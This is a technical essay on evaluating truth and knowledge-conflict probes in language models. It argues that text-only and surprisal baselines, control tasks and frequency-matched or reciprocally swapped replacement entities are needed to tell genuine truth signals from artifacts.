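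The natural choice for such a classifier is an encoder, a language model that turns a whole text into vectors. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights to tell edited passages from unedited ones. *Why So Gullible?* comes close to providing this baseline, although its purpose was to make question answering more robust. It trained the encoder of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, together with a one-layer classifier to recognise altered passages. The input was each passage with its question. About a quarter of the test passages were altered. The classifier found 64.8 percent of these, and 95.8 percent of the passages it flagged were altered.

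These figures imply an accuracy of 81 or 82 percent on a balanced set of passages that all contain an answer, depending on how many of the false alarms fell on such passages. That roughly matches Laraspata and colleagues' conflict probe and is about 9 points below Zhao and colleagues'. The comparison is rough because the passages differed, but it suggests that a small encoder could account for much of a conflict probe's accuracy. Someone should run the encoder on NQ-Swap with the same split.

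But a strong encoder is not a clean test for artifacts. T5 learned from a great deal of text and may well know whom the United States fought in World War I. If it recognises the Taiwan passage for that reason, it has found the contradiction that the dataset is supposed to contain. The evidence on how the detector in *Why So Gullible?* works is mixed:

- GPT-3.5, a far larger model, performed much worse when prompted to find the altered passages. Only 32 percent of those it flagged were altered. This suggests that T5 gained more from training on edited text than from knowing facts, though a prompt is a weak way to draw on a model's knowledge.
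- The detector also helped on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, which the paper takes as a sign that it does not rely on shortcuts. But the researchers altered those passages in the same way, so traces of editing would carry over as well.
- In a second dataset, GPT-4 rewrote the passages, and the sample contained no mismatches. After training on similar rewrites by GPT-3.5, the detector found 63 percent of these passages, almost as many as before. Either it was using facts, or the rewriting left traces of its own.
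- The paper concludes that a detector must train on both kinds of alteration to cope with both. This is easier to explain if it learns traces peculiar to each kind.

Further tests could separate these explanations. An encoder of the same size that starts from random weights has no facts except those in its training passages, so any success on new subjects must come from the wording. Alias swaps also help because they edit a passage without making it false. If the encoder flags passages that put "Petrus" at the gates of heaven as often as passages that put Mary Quant there, it is probably responding to the editing or to the rarity of the name. A fine-tuned encoder that stays near chance despite plenty of training data is easier to interpret, since useful cues in the wording would probably have raised its accuracy.

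### The BERT baseline for true and false statements

The text baseline in truth-probe research is much weaker. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five of the topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by inserting a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for all but one topic and tested it on the topic left out.

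Their baseline was an identical network trained on sentence vectors from the encoder BERT. Its accuracy averaged 0.543 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.56 across topics, while networks trained on the best layer averaged 0.71 for OPT-6.7b and 0.83 for Llama 2-7b. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and again got 0.543 for BERT. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, BERT's AUROC was 0.60 in the original study and 0.61 in the reproduction, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the best OPT layers.

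The BERT result is good evidence that the activations contain something that carries over between topics and that BERT's sentence vectors largely lack, but this could be surprisal. Holding out a topic makes word cues useless, because a list of suspicious atomic numbers doesn't help with cities. An improbability cue still works, since a false value is usually improbable to the model in every topic. Stricter splits therefore favour surprisal over words even more. The baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because Azaria and Mitchell describe training a network on BERT's vectors but don't mention fine-tuning BERT itself.

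### Untrained models and control tasks

A language model's activations contain information about its input even if the model has learned nothing. To measure how well a probe can do with this information alone, researchers can train the same kind of probe on activations from a copy of the model with random weights, using the same passages. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that such probes perform surprisingly well on both words and sentences. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that on grammatical tasks they did clearly better than always guessing the most common label, but far worse than probes on trained models. It attributes their success mostly to the identity of the words.

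An untrained copy of the model is probably a weak baseline at the last position of a long prompt. Its attention layers have not been trained to pick out the answer, so they mix in information from all positions about equally, and one name among a hundred tokens barely affects the activations there. The probe then receives something like a scrambled word count. Training a second probe on the activations at the name itself would be fairer. Another option is to keep the trained word embeddings and randomise only the layers above them, as *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* did in one version.

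The probe itself may also memorise names. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes giving every word a random label and measuring how well a probe can learn these labels. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. Another probe had nearly the same real accuracy, 97.3 percent, but scored 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. For swapped passages, one could give each name a random label that stays the same wherever the name occurs. A probe that learns these labels well can exploit a name leak, although this does not prove that it did.

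Shuffling the training labels is a more common control, but it cannot reveal a shortcut. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses it to check that a probe depends on a real association between labels and activations. A shortcut such as "France means unedited" is also a real association, so shuffling reduces accuracy to chance whether the probe relies on the shortcut or on a signal of truth.

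### PARALLAX and the cost of leaving the text baseline out

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shows how misleading detection scores can be without a text baseline. It compares 22 methods for detecting hallucinated answers on 12 open models and six datasets, although only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains the answers to be judged. In the other two, the model answers freely, and a human expert or another language model judges the answer afterwards.

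Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text baseline compares the TF-IDF vectors of the false answer and the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a dataset with false answers written by ChatGPT. They treat a detector as unproven on a dataset if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's. They introduced a probe called DRIFT, a logistic regression on how the activations, averaged over the answer, change between four of the upper layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. They attribute most of the original score to the way the dataset was made. Some of the drop may also occur because a model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect than deliberately written ones, even for a detector that responds to falsehood.

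The study also tested token probabilities in two ways. One was the mean log probability of the answer's tokens. The other, DRIFT-logp, trains a logistic classifier on several statistics of the log probabilities, including the mean, minimum, variance and slope. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Dataset | Mean log probability | Several statistics | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
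| MedHallu | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Legal | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Testing only the mean on HaluEval would have suggested that probability was useless there. It is unclear which of the other statistics made the difference, but the minimum and the variance are plausible. One very improbable name sharply lowers the minimum but barely changes the mean of a long answer, just as a swapped name barely changes the perplexity of a passage.

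One of the detectors learns from the difference between the activations for an answer and for a corrupted copy of it. When swapped entities were the only corruption, its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.54, close to chance. Learning to recognise swaps therefore barely helped it find the errors that models make by themselves.

*PARALLAX* is a preprint, and its numbers need some caution. The text score is defined as

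s = cos( tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer) )

A cosine stays the same when its two arguments are swapped. The score can therefore measure how similar the two answers are but not which one is false, and it remains unclear how it could produce an AUROC of 0.98.

Some of the paper's claims are also inconsistent with its tables. It states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. It describes the text baseline as close to 0.50 on the freely answered datasets, but the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in one table, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third. If 0.64 is correct, the drop to 0.62 is very small. Although 0.96 is within 0.05 of the text baseline, the paper does not mark DRIFT's result on HaluEval as an artifact. The advice to run a text baseline on every dataset is still sound,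 but the size of the effect still needs to be confirmed.

The 0.05 rule is also a rough guide to what a probe has learned, because two classifiers can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. A better test is to train another classifier on the probe's score and the text baseline's score, then check whether it beats the text baseline alone on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried this by combining probes that detect high-stakes conversations with prompted or fine-tuned language models. Many of the combinations did better than either the probe or the language model alone, which suggests that the two had learned partly different things. The paper's word-count classifier, trained on synthetic conversations, did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

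### Why chance accuracy in early layers does not replace a baseline

A layer profile like Zhao and colleagues', with probes at chance in the early layers, may not rule out a shortcut in the text. One could argue that it does because early layers stay close to the words, so a probe at chance there has found no word cue. Zhao and colleagues infer that these layers hold no information about the conflict.

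But this holds only for the last position, and information about an earlier name takes some layers to reach it. Suppose every prompt ends with the same token, such as the colon after "Answer". Before the first layer, the activation at that position is just the colon's embedding, which is the same for every passage. No probe can do better than chance on identical inputs, even if the word "France" earlier in the prompt predicts the label 96 percent of the time. Chance accuracy in the early layers shows only that the last position did not yet contain information about the name in a form the probe could use.

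Early layers can serve as a text baseline only if they are probed at the positions of the relevant words. The embedding at the name's own position identifies the token, so a probe there is close to the name-only baseline. Averaging the embeddings over the whole passage gives a kind of word count. Hussain and Kantarcioglu averaged activations over all the tokens of the answer. On HaluBench, a single layer a fifth of the way up the model reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.90 near the top.

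Probing the last token is less of a problem with Azaria and Mitchell's statements, because the inserted value often comes at the end, as in "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". The probe then has access to that word from the first layer. But they tested only the upper half of each model, from layer 16 of 32, so their results do not show how well a probe on the earliest layers would have done.

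## Checking what surprisal alone predicts

A text-only baseline can score at chance on passages that surprisal separates almost perfectly, as with Valletta and Brasília, so a surprisal-only baseline is also needed. This is a classifier whose only input is the token probabilities of the model under study. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain any information about truth beyond what surprisal provides.

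Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) proposed this shortcut as a method in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, which used perplexity to detect false claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on relevant evidence and classified a claim as false if its perplexity was above a threshold. "5G helps COVID-19 spread" had a perplexity of 178, while a true sentence about respiratory droplets had one of 5.8. The detector was right about 75.4 percent of 142 scientific claims and 74.4 percent of 340 political ones, but most of the claims were false, and always answering "false" would have been right 71 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. The detector also misclassified true claims with odd wording, and Lee and colleagues suggested that future work should separate high perplexity due to falsehood from high perplexity due to an unusual sentence.

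### Computing the baseline

The procedure needs one pass of the model over each prompt and no access to its activations:

1. Give the model exactly the prompt that the probe uses, including the question and any instructions, and record the log probability of every token.
2. Use character positions to find the tokens that overlap each mention of the entity.
3. Compute the surprisal features for each passage.
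4. Fit a logistic regression to these features on the probe's training passages, and choose its settings on the probe's validation passages.
5. Score the probe's test passages and report the AUROC beside the probe's.

The prompt has to be the same because the surprisal of a name depends on everything before it. If the question comes before the passage, the model may already assign a high probability to the memorised answer, which would widen the gap. The probabilities are also easy to misalign, because the model's output at each position gives the probabilities for the next token. A token's surprisal therefore comes from the output one position earlier. Misaligning them would make the baseline look weak and the probe look good.

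Fitting the regression on training data also determines whether high or low surprisal counts as suspicious. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a perplexity baseline with an AUROC of 0.46 on one dataset and 0.30 on another. A feature with an AUROC of 0.30 is still useful, because reversing its scores would give 0.70. Reversing them after seeing the test results would be cheating, but a regression learns the direction beforehand.

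The difference between the two AUROCs needs a confidence interval, which can be estimated by resampling the test questions with replacement perhaps 1,000 times and recomputing both AUROCs each time. Each resample should keep the original and altered versions of a question's passage together, since they are not independent.

### Sum, average and maximum

Let s₁, …, sₖ be the surprisals of the k tokens in one mention of a name. The main candidates for the baseline are:

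| Feature | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity surprisal | s₁ + … + sₖ | High for rare names even when they fit |
| Average over the name | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k | Low for names with many tokens |
| Maximum over the name | max(s₁, …, sₖ) | Ignores every token but one |
| Words after the name | Average surprisal of the next m tokens | Misses a clash with earlier text |
| Whole-passage perplexity | exp(average surprisal of all n tokens) | Dilutes the effect of one name |
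| Surprisal minus unconditional surprisal | s₁ + … + sₖ + ln p(e) | Needs an estimate of p(e) |

Only the sum is the surprisal of the name itself. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The average and the maximum can rank names differently. In this invented example, the common name is a single token and the rare one has four:

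| Name | Token surprisals (nats) | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rare | 7.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 10.6 | 2.65 | 7.0 |

The rare name is over 700 times less probable, yet its average surprisal per token is lower. Its last two tokens add almost no surprisal because few names begin with the same pieces. If the replacements in a dataset tend to be longer than the originals, averaging over tokens can hide the difference in total surprisal or even reverse it.

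Taking the maximum over an entity's tokens works well when the error is in a single token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scores each entity by the highest probe output among its tokens, and gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Similarly, if Michael Caine replaces Michael Jordan, only the surname differs.

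Baselines in research on hallucinated answers often cover the whole text instead of the entity. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, introduced a probe called PINOSE and compared it with two such baselines:

PPL(AVE) = −(1/J) Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ

PPL(MAX) = maxⱼ (−log pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j in statement i, and J is the number of tokens in the statement. Despite its name, PPL(AVE) is the average surprisal, not perplexity, because the formula leaves out the exponential. This doesn't change its AUROC, which depends only on how the statements rank. *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses the same two formulas for sentences.

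On 1,000 statements from a true/false benchmark by Azaria and Mitchell, PPL(MAX) had an AUROC of 0.61 for Llama2-7B, compared with 0.90 for their probe. This is some evidence that truth probes can use more than surprisal. But PPL(MAX) takes the maximum over the entire statement. In "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", the maximum may fall on "Hydrogen", which is the same in the true version, and then the score doesn't reflect the false number. The surprisal of "34" alone could do much better. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the minimum and maximum probability over only the exact answer tokens.

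Zhang and colleagues also tested answers that Llama2-7B wrote itself. On three question sets, PPL(MAX) had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes far outperformed uncertainty baselines on long answers written by the model under study. Neither result carries over to swapped passages, because a model tends to write text that it assigns high probability, including its mistakes, whereas a program that swaps names doesn't use the model's probabilities.

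### Where a name begins and ends

Many tokenisers attach the preceding space to a word, so a name can have different tokens at the start of a text and in mid-sentence. A search for one fixed token sequence will miss some mentions, so it is safer to locate names by character position. Sometimes a token also extends past the text being measured. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-2 splits "Predictive" after the "P", so its token probabilities can't give the surprisal of the first three letters. If a token joins the end of a name to other characters, the simplest rule is to count the whole token in both versions of the passage.

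Kiegeland and colleagues point out that summing also omits the probability that the word ends after its last token. Suppose a tokeniser writes "Paris" as one token and "Parisian" as "Paris" followed by "ian". The probability of the token "Paris" then covers both words. The surprisal of "Paris" as a complete word is the token's surprisal plus the negative logarithm of the probability that the next token starts something new, such as a space or a comma. If this probability is 0.9, the correction is 0.1 nats, but at 0.3 it is 1.2 nats. The correction should matter most for short names that are also the beginnings of longer words.

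The number of tokens can be a shortcut too. Tokenisers usually split rare names into more pieces, so a classifier may be able to recognise altered passages by the name's token count alone. A flexible classifier that receives both the sum and the average of the name's token surprisals can recover the count by dividing the sum by the average. The text-only baseline should therefore include the count as well, because otherwise its effect will look like an effect of surprisal.

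### From a gap in nats to an AUROC

Suppose that entity surprisal averages 4 nats in the original passages and 9 in the altered ones, and that it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 in each class. If we draw one passage at random from each class, the difference between them has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal:

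AUROC = Φ(5 / 4.24) = 0.88

The best threshold for classifying single passages is halfway between the means, at 6.5 nats. Each mean is 2.5 nats from the threshold, so the accuracy is Φ(2.5 / 3) = 0.80. A probe's accuracy of 90 percent should be compared with this figure, not with the AUROC of 0.88.

The same data give a higher score if we compare the two versions of one passage and guess that the more surprising one was altered. Their surprisals will usually be correlated, because some positions are hard to predict whichever name fills them. If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the difference is 3 × √(2(1 − r)). For r = 0.5, this is 3, and the accuracy is Φ(5 / 3) = 0.95.

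Comparing paired figures with unpaired ones can lead to errors in both directions. If a probe scores 90 percent on single passages and surprisal scores 95 percent on pairs, surprisal looks better, even though it scores only 80 percent on single passages. Conversely, a probe that only reads off entity surprisal would score 0.95 on pairs and appear to beat a baseline with an AUROC of 0.88. Zhao and colleagues' 90 percent is for single passages and Krestnikov's percentages are for pairs, so they cannot be compared directly.

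Whole-passage perplexity shows how large this effect can be. In a passage of 200 tokens, a 5-nat gap at one mention raises the average surprisal by 5 / 200 = 0.025 nats and the perplexity by about 2.5 percent. Passages differ much more than this in how predictable they are. If the standard deviation of the average surprisal between passages is 0.3 nats, the AUROC of perplexity is Φ(0.025 / 0.42) = 0.52. But within a pair, all the other tokens are the same. If their surprisals don't change either, the version with the more surprising name always has the higher total, and perplexity does as well as entity surprisal:

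| | Entity surprisal | Whole-passage perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on single passages | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Best accuracy on single passages | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A probe could still use a surprisal shortcut even if perplexity barely differs between the classes. Perplexity is based on the average surprisal over all 200 tokens, but the model computes a probability distribution at every position, so the probe could use the surprisal at the name alone.

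### Later mentions, following words and common names

The surprisal of the first mention should be its own feature, because copying makes later mentions easy to predict. A sum over all mentions also depends on how often the name is repeated. If the answer in a true passage has a surprisal of 4 nats at the first mention and 1 nat at each of five later ones, the total is 9 nats, the same as for an altered passage whose new name appears once with a surprisal of 9 nats. The average surprisal of the later mentions can be a separate feature, since it may still differ between true and altered passages.

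Measuring surprisal on the words after the name picks up mismatches that the name's own surprisal can't include. If a passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, "1917" may become less probable. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs like "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" in four open models, and calculated what proportion of the shift in perplexity came from the words that differed. In tests of pronoun agreement and of whether a noun was animate, these words explained at most half of the shift, and a small part of the rest fell on the full stop in three of the models. The measure averages over the changed words instead of adding them up, so it may understate their combined contribution. Prins and colleagues also put both sentences of a pair into one prompt, which is unlike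 a passage with a single swap. Still, a baseline that stops at the last token of the name may miss a good part of the surprise. A window of perhaps ten tokens after the first mention is easy to add. These tokens are usually identical in both versions, so any difference in their surprisal comes from the context.

Subtracting the unconditional surprisal, −ln p(e), from entity surprisal removes the part due to the name's rarity and leaves −PMI. This can make the baseline stronger. Suppose that, in the example with means of 4 and 9 nats, 5 of the within-class variance of 9 comes from differences in how common the names are and 4 from everything else, and that the names are equally common on average in both classes. Removing the frequency part reduces the standard deviation to 2 and raises the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96. In that dataset, raw entity surprisal would understate how well the model's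 probabilities predict the label. In practice the estimate of p(e) is noisy, so it is better to give the regression both surprisals and let it fit the weights.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025) reports the same weakness of raw surprisal. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues labelled 18,785 words and phrases in biographies written by ChatGPT as hallucinated or correct, and scored them with Llama3-8B. The average surprisal of an entity's tokens had an AUROC of 0.57 and flagged too many correct entities. The Focus method reached 0.78. It gives more weight to tokens that occur in few documents before it computes surprisal, which lowers the scores of rare words. But it also ignores words that are not keywords, adds entropy to the score and raises a token's score when earlier tokens scored high, so the comparison doesn't show how much the frequency correction contributed.

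Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted distribution. *HD-NDEs* gives versions of both its formulas that use entropy in place of surprisal. Entropy can't separate the classes at the start of the first mention in a swapped passage, because the text up to that point is the same in both versions, and so is the entropy. It can still help when combined with surprisal. A name with a surprisal of 5 nats is unremarkable where the entropy is also 5 nats, but suspicious where the entropy is 0.5. A paired comparison automatically adjusts for positions where the next token is hard to predict, and adding entropy as a second feature lets a classifier of single passages make some of that adjustment.

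The final baseline should therefore combine several features, though the AUROC of each alone is also worth reporting. Relying on one summary statistic is risky, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's classifier with several log-probability statistics did far better on HaluEval than the mean log-probability alone.

### Testing whether the probe adds anything

To find out whether the probe uses the same information as the baseline, one can group the test passages into narrow bands of entity surprisal and compute the probe's AUROC within each band. A probe that relies only on entity surprisal should score little better than chance within a band, while one that detects something else should keep part of its performance.

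Within a band, the AUROC of surprisal alone won't fall exactly to 0.5, because the altered passages still tend towards the upper end. If mean surprisal is 4 nats for unaltered passages and 9 nats for altered ones, the AUROC is about 0.55 in the band from 6 to 7 nats and about 0.63 in a band from 5 to 8. The probe's AUROC has to be higher than these figures. Narrower bands reduce the remaining effect of surprisal but contain fewer passages.

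A lack of overlap between the classes is harder to deal with. If the dataset has 1,000 passages of each kind, the band from 6 to 7 nats contains about 94 originals and 94 altered passages, but the band from 0 to 1 contains about 67 originals and only two or three altered ones. If the class means were 12 nats apart, even the band halfway between them would contain only about 18 of each. The true names in those passages would have unusually high surprisal and the false names unusually low surprisal, so a probe's performance on them may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest. Passages in the same band of entity surprisal can also still differ in the other features, so it is better to form the bands from the combined baseline's score.

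Adding the probe's score to the baseline, as suggested for the text classifier, also works here and uses all the passages at once. With logistic regression, the gain on N test passages is

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ ln [ p₊(yᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ) ]

Here p₀(yᵢ) is the probability that the regression gives to the correct label of passage i without the probe's score, and p₊(yᵢ) is the probability with it. A positive Δ means that the score helps. Kiegeland and colleagues use the same kind of measure to test whether surprisal helps predict reading times in a regression that already includes a word's length and its unconditional surprisal. Each training passage's score must come from a probe that was not trained on that passage. A probe does better on its own training data than on new passages, so the regression would otherwise give its scores too much weight.

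A positive Δ doesn't prove that the probe detects something other than surprise. The regression assumes that the log odds of the label change linearly with each feature. This is correct for surprisal if it is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in altered and unaltered passages, but if it varies more among the altered ones, the true relationship is curved. A probe whose score is a curved function of surprisal could then improve the prediction without adding any new information. Adding squared terms to the baseline or using a more flexible classifier for it reduces this risk.

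Noise in the features causes a similar error. The model's probabilities are exact, but any one feature only approximates the surprise that a probe might pick up. Suppose this surprise has a mean of 4 nats in one class and 9 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. The surprisal feature and the probe each measure it with independent error of standard deviation 2. Each has an AUROC of 0.84 alone, and together they reach 0.86 because averaging two measurements reduces the error. Adding the probe therefore improves the prediction even though the probe measures only surprise.

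One can also regress the probe's score on the surprisal features, subtract the prediction and compute the AUROC of what remains. This can understate the performance of a probe that really detects truth. A perfect probe would score 1 for every altered passage and 0 for every original, but its score would still correlate with surprisal because the altered passages are more surprising. After the subtraction, its AUROC would drop from 1 to 0.96 if the surprisal gap is 5 nats and to 0.76 if the gap is 12, again with a standard deviation of 3.

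To avoid this, one can estimate the relationship between score and surprisal within each class. The perfect truth probe gives the same score throughout a class, so nothing is subtracted and its AUROC stays at 1. But a probe that measures only surprise would also keep a higher AUROC than before, 0.66 with the measurement errors from the example above. If the relationship is curved, some of the effect of surprisal can also remain in the score. A result slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for a truth signal, and it helps to run the same calculation on an artificial score made from surprisal and noise to see what AUROC surprisal alone produces.

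### Why equal AUROC does not mean the same mechanism

If the probe and the surprisal baseline both have an AUROC of 0.88, they may still use different information. Combining two normally distributed scores with that AUROC would give an AUROC of 0.95 if their errors were independent, but it would stay at 0.88 if their errors were identical.

A probe that adds nothing to the surprisal baseline may still be responding to the contradiction. Part of the surprise at a swapped name comes from the stored fact, so a probe that responded to the contradiction could rank the passages much as surprisal does. The comparison can show that the dataset doesn't favor either explanation, but not which one is true.

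*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in probes fitted on cases where a model gives the answers prescribed for it. The truth and the prescribed answer explain the labels equally well, so testing on more cases of the same kind can't show which one the probe tracks. The paper concludes that the test has to include cases where the possible targets predict different labels. For swapped passages, these would be true names to which the model assigns low probability and false names to which it assigns high probability.

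## Choosing replacement entities matched on frequency and perplexity

Choosing replacements more carefully can shrink the surprisal shortcut before anyone trains a probe. A replacement can be matched to the original on frequency, so that it is about as common, or on perplexity, so that the model assigns the text about the same probability as before. Matching on frequency alone leaves the fit gap, the part of the surprisal gap that depends on how well each name suits the passage. Matching on perplexity can narrow the fit gap too, but not for the facts a model has learned best.

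Some recent datasets match replacements to the original answers only by the kind of name. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) collects 76,953 distinct entities from the passages of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and replaces each answer with a random entity of the same type. Its bank lists each entity once, like Longpre and colleagues' pool of answers, so the replacements are probably rarer than the originals. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its questions from PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. It takes each replacement from another question about the same relation, such as who directed a film, and rejects aliases of the true answer, but it does not match the popularity of the two questions' subjects.

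### Matching on frequency

There are three common ways to measure how frequent a name is:

| Source | What it counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | Occurrences of the name as a string | "Jordan" is a country, a river and a basketball player |
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to the entity's page | Readers' interest differs from mentions in text |
| Unconditional model probability | How readily the model produces the name | Very large samples needed for rare names |

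Corpus counts are a good choice if the model's training text is public. Page views distinguish entities that share a name. To match on page views, one could use Longpre and colleagues' popularity policy with a separate range for each original answer, such as half to twice its views.

Matching replacement entities by broad popularity band is not enough. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* divides the subjects of its questions into three tiers, and the top tier runs from 2,893 to 492,490 monthly page views. If a name's probability were proportional to its page views, two names from that tier could differ in probability by a factor of 170, or 5.1 nats of surprisal. Matching page views to within a factor of two would keep the difference below 0.7 nats.

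The unconditional probability p(e) comes closest to what we want to match, because it is the frequency term in the model's own surprisal. Matching on the name's probability in the passage with the subject hidden may be better, because it controls for both frequency and wording. For the capital of Malta, that means finding a city about as probable as "Valletta" after "The capital of that country is". Any remaining difference in surprisal then comes mostly from knowing the subject.

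Replacements should also come from the same relation, since "person" or "place" is too broad a category, but even this can produce absurd results. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, random choices within a relation made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. John Farrow, a film director who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began in 2008, became its director. Matching people on period, sex and nationality as well helps avoid such results. *Believed but Not Said* also matches the form of some answers, so that a four-digit year replaces another four-digit year. Each extra condition leaves fewer candidates, and a small relation may have none of similar frequency.

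After matching, the builder should check that the two classes are balanced. For a feature such as ln p(e), the standardised difference is

d = (altered mean − original mean) / √[(σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2]

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the two classes. If the feature is normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC is Φ(d / √2). A d of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.53, and a d of 0.5 gives 0.64. Equal means are not sufficient. If the originals include both very famous and very obscure names while the replacements all come from the middle, d can be zero and a flexible classifier can still use the extremes.

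### The reciprocal swap

A reciprocal swap balances the names exactly and needs no frequency estimates. If the true answer is X in passage A and Y in passage B, the swap puts Y in A and X in B. Together with the originals, this gives four versions, in which each passage and each name appears once in the original class and once in the altered class.

Now consider any score that adds a term for the passage (a or b) to a term for the name (x or y):

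| | Name X | Name Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A | a + x (original) | a + y (altered) |
| Passage B | b + x (altered) | b + y (original) |

Within these four versions, the AUROC is the share of comparisons in which an altered version scores above an original one. There are four comparisons, and the altered score minus the original score is

- y − x for A with Y against A with X
- x − y for B with X against B with Y
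- a − b for A with Y against B with Y
- b − a for B with X against A with X

The differences come in pairs of opposite sign, so whatever their values, half of the comparisons favour the altered version, with ties counting as half, and the AUROC is 0.5. The name's frequency, spelling and number of tokens are part of the name term, so none of them can separate the classes. The passage's topic and the text it shares with its altered version are part of the passage term.

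Over a whole dataset, additive scores have the same mean in both classes, but their AUROC can differ slightly from 0.5 because the scores may be more spread out in one class.

The cancellation also depends on how often each passage mentions its answer. Suppose A mentions its answer five times and B once, and a word-count classifier adds a contribution for every mention. Altering A changes its score by 5(y − x), while altering B changes its score by x − y, so the changes don't cancel. Paired passages should therefore mention their answers the same number of times. All four versions also have to be in either the training data or the test data, not split between them.

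The swap does nothing about the fit gap. In this invented example, all figures are in nats, and the entity surprisal is the surprisal from frequency minus the PMI:

| Version | From frequency | PMI | Entity surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with X (original) | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B with Y (original) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| A with Y (altered) | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| B with X (altered) | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The frequency column averages 10.5 in both classes, but entity surprisal averages 3 in the originals and 9 in the altered versions. Each altered version has higher surprisal than either original, so surprisal has an AUROC of 1. The argument above doesn't apply to surprisal because the PMI depends on the name and the passage together and can't be written as the sum of a name term and a passage term.

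Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used a related design to build up to a million short statements from Wikidata facts in 37 relations. They made each false statement by inserting an answer that is true of someone else, so "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" became "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". If the false answers in such a dataset are just the true ones reshuffled within each relation, every name occurs equally often in both classes, as in a reciprocal swap. Wu and Wei wanted pairs with shared wording because in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone.

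With a million labels, the AUROC of the truth probes on the Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 at 72 billion. We would expect this if larger models encode more facts and the probes detect that knowledge. But a model that encodes which branch of the armed forces someone served in should also assign higher surprisal to the wrong branch, so the AUROC of entity surprisal would probably rise with model size too.

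### Perplexity matching step by step

Servedio and colleagues developed a method that uses the model's own probabilities to choose plausible falsehoods. They applied it to Azaria and Mitchell's short true/false statements, not to passages. For each true statement, it works as follows:

1. Put the true value into a template, as in "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", and make a candidate sentence from every other value of that property in the dataset. Compute the perplexity (PP) of each sentence with the model under study.
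2. Keep the fact only if the true sentence is among the α|C| sentences with the lowest perplexity, where |C| is the number of candidates including the true one. This is meant to select facts the model knows.
3. Keep only the false sentences c for which PP(c) < (1 + β) PP(true).
4. Rescale the perplexities so that the lowest in the whole candidate set is 0 and the highest is 1. Give each remaining false sentence the weight exp(−rescaled perplexity), and divide by the sum of the weights to get sampling probabilities.
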